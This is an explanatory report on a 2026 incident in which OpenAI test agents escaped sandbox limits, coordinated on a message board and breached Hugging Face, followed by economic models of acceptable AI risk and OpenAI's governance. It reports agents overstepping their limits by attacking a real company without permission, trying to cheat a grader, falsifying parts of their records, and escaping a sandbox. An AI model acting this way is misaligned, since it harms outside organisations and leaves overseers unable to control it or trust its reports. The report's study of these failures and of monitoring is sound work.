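In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI (copies of a model that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face. The trouble started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers), and many were not allowed to contact one another or use the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking others for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant it was.

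On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the internal service. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the agents' messages as a side effect, and resumed testing on 7 July.

The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had also left out many of the protections it uses for public models, to measure what these ones could do. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a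 nonprofit that tests AI models, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Most of the messages were about cheating. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

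Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and took limited private data and some of the company's internal passwords. A few agents refused to take part. Another agent noted that it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a group of research computers on 19 July. An OpenAI security alert that day prompted an investigation, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the break-in began. Staff linked the activity to the Hugging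 Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the link the next day.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but was not running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

METR's account is independent but limited. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes any important removals. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, and a company depends on such records to find out what its agents have done.

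### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Not For Private Gain says that Anthropic's and Meta's models had accidentally been left without a sandbox, and considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found such actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026).

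By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. It is largely unclear from that number how many did any harm. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says the lawsuit singles it out for a risk that all major developers face.

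The lawsuit also describes an agent that escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before staff intervened. OpenAI's detection had evidently improved a great deal since July, but its ability to stop a run had not improved as much.

### What the incidents say about self-control

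The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a leading company can miss serious warnings about its own models. OpenAI had better information than anyone else, and some of its staff had seen the signs, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Checks that apply only to releases would not have covered the main model involved, because it was never meant for the public.

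However, nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused these failures. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how its staff passed on warnings, and a nonprofit lab could have the same problem. It is also unclear whether an outside body would have done better. An evaluator who visited once a month might have missed the message board, and there is little public evidence of what the OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee knew at the time. Requiring monitors on every test would probably have helped more than giving another group a veto.

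OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing a detailed account, calling the breach a "warning shot" and bringing in METR. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it, and METR's staff admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting it in. This is a good reason to make investigations compulsory. METR now wants independent researchers to trace serious misbehaviour to its causes in training, which it says could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

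### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, companies may have much less time to notice and correct mistakes like these. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility, using "intelligence explosion" to mean a sudden acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

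The mechanism is the same feedback loop that has begun to form inside Anthropic, where each model helps build the next. The authors cite Anthropic's report that the share of research and development its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

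Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so whether progress speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because this workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for the rising difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1.

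Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. An advance that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The authors stress that this result relies on limited data and simplified assumptions. Nobody knows whether experiments need more computing power in proportion to the size of the largest models. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. Some tasks may also resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. The authors say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed, though they think the newest systems are getting close. They consider full automation within a few years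 a serious possibility but do not predict it.

Their main worry is that a company's models could improve faster than anyone's ability to supervise them. A misaligned model, one that does not behave as its developers intend, could also corrupt the models it helps to build. Outside bodies would see little of this, since companies use new models internally first. A state or company far ahead of everyone else might overpower the institutions meant to restrain it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to require reports on how far AI has automated AI research and to consider independent evaluations. They also want governments to prepare ways to constrain an acceleration in advance, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once it began.

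### Objections and replies

Critics of these checks can fairly say that AI has not yet caused mass harm. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, and OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected. When technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other American organisations in November 2026, the homeland security secretary suggested that superintelligence was responsible, but investigators found ordinary causes. Supporters of checks reply that a good record with today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's forecast, and the incidents so far show only that models can act outside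 their limits, not how much damage they will do.

A related objection is that these were tests, in which companies deliberately give models difficult hacking tasks and remove their usual protections. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the software and instructions used around its public chatbot. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write its report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the company's chief executive saw no malice on OpenAI's part, though Hugging Face still had to deal with a real intrusion. A similar attack by a public model is therefore much less likely, but the evidence is less reassuring about what happens inside labs, where the most powerful models run first. The agents started sending messages during training in May, before the test that led to the breach, and the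 escape in September also happened during training.

The claim that safety sells has some support. After the breach, several American banks restricted what their own AI agents could do, and one source told Reuters it had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). Losing such customers would cost AI companies money. But customers can only respond to misbehavior they know about, and OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving since May without public disclosure.

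## How much risk would justify slowing growth?

A few economists and philosophers have tried to combine in one calculation the lives and income that opponents of restraint say delay would lose and the harm that supporters say haste might cause. In the best-known attempt, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone richer each year but might also kill everyone, and asks how long a society should keep it running.

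### A rule for when to stop

In the simplest version, consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year it runs carries a chance d of human extinction. Society runs the AI for T years and then switches it off, so consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT) and the probability of survival is e^(−dT). If people survive, they stay at that level of consumption from then on.

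Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by the fraction g. It also adds a chance d of losing all those later years. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it v. The expected loss is d × v, so society should continue as long as

g > d × v.

The number of people and the number of future years affect both sides equally, so they cancel out. The formal version gives the same rule. If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, society chooses T to maximize e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT)). At the best T, v = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) equals g/d, where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption.

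Economists often value an American life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is about 6.

Suppose g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent. The expected loss from a year of AI is 6 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should switch the AI on. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra purchase matters less to them and a year of life contains more to enjoy, and society should stop when v reaches 10. If d is 2 per cent instead, the expected loss is 12 per cent from the start, and society should never switch the AI on. Society should switch it on only if d is below about 1.7 per cent.

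### Why the answer ranges from 2 to 33 per cent

How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with γ (gamma), which also measures how much people dislike risk. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3 it adds a quarter as much. The table gives the best choice in each case when g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent, with today's consumption set to 1.

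| γ | Value of a year of life, v | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to rise by 4, so society keeps accepting the risk for 40 years. When γ is 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, and growth of 57 per cent is enough to raise it from 6 to 10.

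Many macroeconomists use values of γ above 1. Jones also finds the logarithmic case unappealing, because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. With γ at 1.5, a common middle estimate, the same formula gives eight years of running the AI and a total risk of about 8 per cent, still much higher than most people would accept from a new power station.

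### If AI also lengthens life

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10 per cent or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

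| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would add little to wellbeing when γ is 2 or more. At a γ of 2, the average American already has a wellbeing of 6, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. The value of longer life has no such ceiling, because a second century is worth about as much as the first, apart from any discount for being further in the future. Longer life is also easy to compare with the risk of extinction, since both change people's chances of dying.

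This result depends on treating a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse and would accept less risk. His model also assumes that only the dangerous AI can lengthen lives. If weaker models could help to find the same cures, the gamble would look much less attractive.

### If stopping is also dangerous

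In Jones's simplest model, a society that switches off its AI is safe. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing dangerous technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones.

A pause does nothing about state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous stage of technology. If that stage carries a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and it takes 50 years to reach a safer one, the total risk is about 5 per cent. Getting there twice as fast halves the risk, while staying forever makes extinction eventually certain. Growth also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In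 one simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that by 0.7 percentage points.

Speed's effect on transition risk is less clear. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, faster development is more dangerous unless society responds by spending more on safety. AI that speeds up AI research could easily have this effect. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

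They do not present this as an argument against regulation. Faster growth helps in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, and they say their results do not support Andreessen's apparent view that society should never give up much for safety. The results on state risk also apply to technology advancing together, so we can learn little from them about AI that gets ahead of the defences against it.

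The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an early draft of the Kuznets curve model because it blamed the risk on consumption, when new technology is the more likely cause, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model avoids this problem. A harder objection to answer came from a commenter in a 2019 online discussion of the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, who pointed out that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. AI companies that fear losing to rivals may behave similarly. If so, growth would not make anyone more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion can fail if governments handle risk badly enough for long enough.

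### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-author of the race model described earlier, compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 more years to live on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

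(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. A third option is to wait for better safety, and a simple example shows the idea behind Bostrom's larger models. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Launching now gives each person an 80 per cent chance of reaching the new world. If another year of safety work would cut the risk to 10 per cent, waiting raises that chance to about 88 per cent (97.5 per cent of 90 per cent). If it would cut the risk only to 18 per cent, the chance stays at about 80 per cent.

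Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it. In many of his scenarios the best plan is therefore to develop superintelligence quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If he is right, the most useful safeguard is one that can stop a finished model from being deployed. He also finds that a medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years would today.

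He is wary of attempts to bring about a pause in practice. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and a ban on civilian work may push development into secret military projects. Computing power may also pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The most obvious gap in Bostrom's calculation, which he acknowledges, is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. According to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, if future lives count as much as present ones and humanity could last forever, extinction at any date is an infinite loss that no finite gain can offset. If people discount the future, faster growth now may be worth having even if it leads to certain extinction later. In Jones's model, however, giving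 the future more weight also makes longer lives more valuable. In one of his examples, where AI brings both infinite consumption and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent.

### Nobody knows the risk

Jones describes his two values for d, 1 and 2 per cent a year, as "completely made up". Better figures are hard to find. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the average was above 10 per cent. Bostrom runs his calculations for starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, while Huang's estimate for the years to 2030 is zero.

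Agreeing on the total risk would not settle the matter, because the rule uses a yearly figure. In Jones's example, society should switch the AI on if a 10 per cent risk is spread over 20 years, or about 0.5 per cent a year, but leave it off if the same risk is spread over five years, or about 2.1 per cent a year. The benefits are also uncertain. Growth of 10 per cent a year would be five times the American average of the past 150 years, and if AI brought only 5 per cent growth, the highest acceptable yearly risk, d, would fall to about 0.8 per cent.

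The case for spending money on safety depends less on the exact level of risk than the case for slowing growth does. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year ($300 billion in a $30 trillion economy) to reduce the risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries, even after allowing for the possibility that much of the money would achieve little and giving no weight to future generations. The main exceptions are cases where the risk is very low and the spending is ineffective.

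Slowing down can also make AI safer, which Jones's first paper leaves out. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version does favour a pause in some cases.

### Whose risk, and whose gain?

Most of these calculations have a single decision-maker who acts for everyone. In Jones's basic model, everybody also gains the same growth and faces the same danger, so it makes no difference who decides, but it matters a lot once people's circumstances vary.

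If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and should accept the risk for any growth above 2.5 per cent. Someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse it even for 10 per cent growth. These two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to accept the risk. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones.

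By this logic, the rich leaders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. An executive who consumes 100 times the average has a v of about 700, and should refuse 10 per cent growth if the yearly risk is above roughly 0.014 per cent. Yet Altman and Amodei warn of possible catastrophe and run companies that build frontier models. They may think the yearly risk is tiny, or that a rival would build the same thing anyway. They may also want influence or a place in history, which a measure of consumption leaves out. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) suggests another explanation beside his 33 per cent result: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?"

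The gains may also be uneven. Suppose d is 1.5 per cent and v is 6, so each year of AI carries an expected loss equal to 9 per cent of a year's consumption. Average growth of 10 per cent would justify that risk. But if half the population gets 20 per cent growth and the other half gets none, the second half takes the risk for no reward, unless AI also lengthens their lives. Owners of AI companies are likely to be in the half that gains.

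A decision-maker who ignores future generations will also take bigger gambles. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques may fail to reduce the danger because they encourage such people to deploy AGI sooner.

Outside evaluators could help narrow the range of estimates for d. But how much danger to accept for a higher income is a question of values. Engineers and chief executives have no special expertise on that question, and nobody has asked most of the people who would share the risk.

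## Has OpenAI's nonprofit been able to restrain the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit has had legal control over the business since the business was created. In November 2023 its board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within five days. The nonprofit's current powers are narrower and date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

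### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They expected nonprofit status to free the lab from pressure to earn a return. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

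OpenAI's 2018 charter, which sets out how it would pursue its mission, says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) discusses this promise alongside similar ones from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The charter also contains an unusual commitment, which critics call "stop-and-assist". If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The aim was to avoid a race in which every lab cuts precautions to stay ahead.

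By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. Its leaders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and sold stakes in it, but they capped what each investor could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested. Someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and if the stake turned out to be worth $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

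The nonprofit's board had complete control of the new company, including the choice of chief executive. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, partly in return for rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights did not extend to AGI, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

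### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left the board during 2023, including Reid Hoffman, the advocate of blitzscaling, which left six. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the outsiders needed Sutskever's vote.

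Sutskever supplied much of the case for removing Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the outside directors had asked him for a memo. The 52-page memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people it concerned.

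On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to run the company.

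Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his board seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat.

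WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to review Altman's removal, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, though his conduct had not made the removal necessary. Altman then rejoined the board.

The directors had no hold over the company's staff or computing power. Employees could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them and already supplied the computing power. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the collapse of the company would have ended that sale. The directors weakened their position further by giving staff and investors almost no examples of what Altman had done wrong. The employees' letter complained that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That gave employees no reason to stay, though it could be true,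 since the nonprofit board's duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival.

It is less clear that the board was trying to slow anything down. WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In a 2024 interview, however, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the nonprofit could have halted a particular model. But a board that cannot dismiss a chief executive it distrusts will also find it hard to overrule him about a release.

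### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped fund OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competing AI company. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and others, claiming that they had unjustly enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, meaning an obligation to use donated money for the public purpose it was given for. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the amount at stake at $150 billion.

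On 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Under the verdict form, they had to decide timing first and skip the rest if the claims were late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The jury's findings were advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted them two days later, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

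Musk asked the court for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal before the rest of the case ended. As of 10 August 2026, according to Mondaq, the court had not granted one and Musk had not appealed. The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and his company xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and by making exclusive deals over technology and computing power. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and has appointed a mediator. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition.

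No court has therefore decided how far OpenAI could depart from its original purpose. However, its directors' sworn testimony at the trial is the best public evidence of how the nonprofit now works.

### The conditions of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. State attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California both investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control, and on 28 October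 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan.

The table, drawn from Not For Private Gain's comparison, sets the outcome beside the original design and the abandoned proposal.

| | 2019 design | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
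| Priority of the mission over profit | In everything | None | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the company, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or give any other class of shares a vote on electing directors. These terms appear in OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025), and Delaware's terms are nearly the same.

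Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot choose directors, but they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote. The Foundation had 26 per cent of the equity after the restructuring. If it voted all of that against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. This makes it difficult for other shareholders to remove directors, though directors may still worry about it.

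On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose testers at the invented company that could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early had put the risk of a $500 billion disaster at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The victims' expected loss would then be about $480 million, and a board that balances interests might well decide that the $2 billion outweighs it. OpenAI's directors could not count the $2 billion as a gain to shareholders. They would have to ask whether releasing the model now would do more for humanity than waiting. They could still conclude that it would, because users benefit and revenue pays for further research, so commercial reasons can affect the decision when they are presented as serving the mission.

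The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can demand extra protections and halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive all the information its directors do about AI safety. A contract gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions.

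It is uncertain how far this right extends. The memorandum specifically mentions halting releases, but it also gives the committee oversight of safety in "model development and deployment", so the committee may also be able to stop a training run or a dangerous test. A September 2024 board resolution and the contract define the committee's powers in full, but OpenAI has published neither.

The attorneys general also obtained ways to monitor the company. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco.

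Enforcement by public officials matters because shareholders have little reason to sue a company for putting profit first. According to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to serve its public mission. The attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors, but they have much less authority over the company itself, except through the promises OpenAI made to them.

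Attorney General Bonta said that the concessions he obtained ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

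### What the safety committee has done

Kolter gave some evidence against Weissman's view at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is sworn testimony that the check has worked. It would be more useful if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and over what danger. A two-week wait for a missing test result would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a three-month delay of a flagship product during a race with Anthropic. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

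The committee's power to halt releases did not apply to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The decision in June not to stop the test looks like one about safety and security, where only the mission should count. A power to stop the testing would have helped only if the committee had known about the problem, and Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the early warnings. After the breach, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

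The committee's part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents the delay as the company's own decision. The post describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It adds that the committee "may" oversee these decisions, which is weaker wording than one would expect for a body with an approval right. OpenAI may have meant only that minor decisions do not go to the committee. Either way, the public cannot tell whether the committee demanded the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

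A lack of staff may explain some of this. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any employees helping them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but it still had no chief executive. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

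Taylor has a point about research. The company has the models, the computers and nearly all the experts, so duplicating its safety teams in a charity would be wasteful. But checking the company's safety work is a separate job that also takes time and expertise. Directors who meet occasionally and depend on OpenAI's leaders for information would probably have learned even less than those leaders did about the warnings in May.

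The Foundation could fix this, because the memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the company's models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A few full-time investigators would cost very little compared with OpenAI's computing bills. The agreement on these services is not public, so the committee may get more help than critics think.

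### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is a weaker check when the directors would be judging themselves. In the autumn of 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were also directors of the company. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July, and their firms are OpenAI customers.

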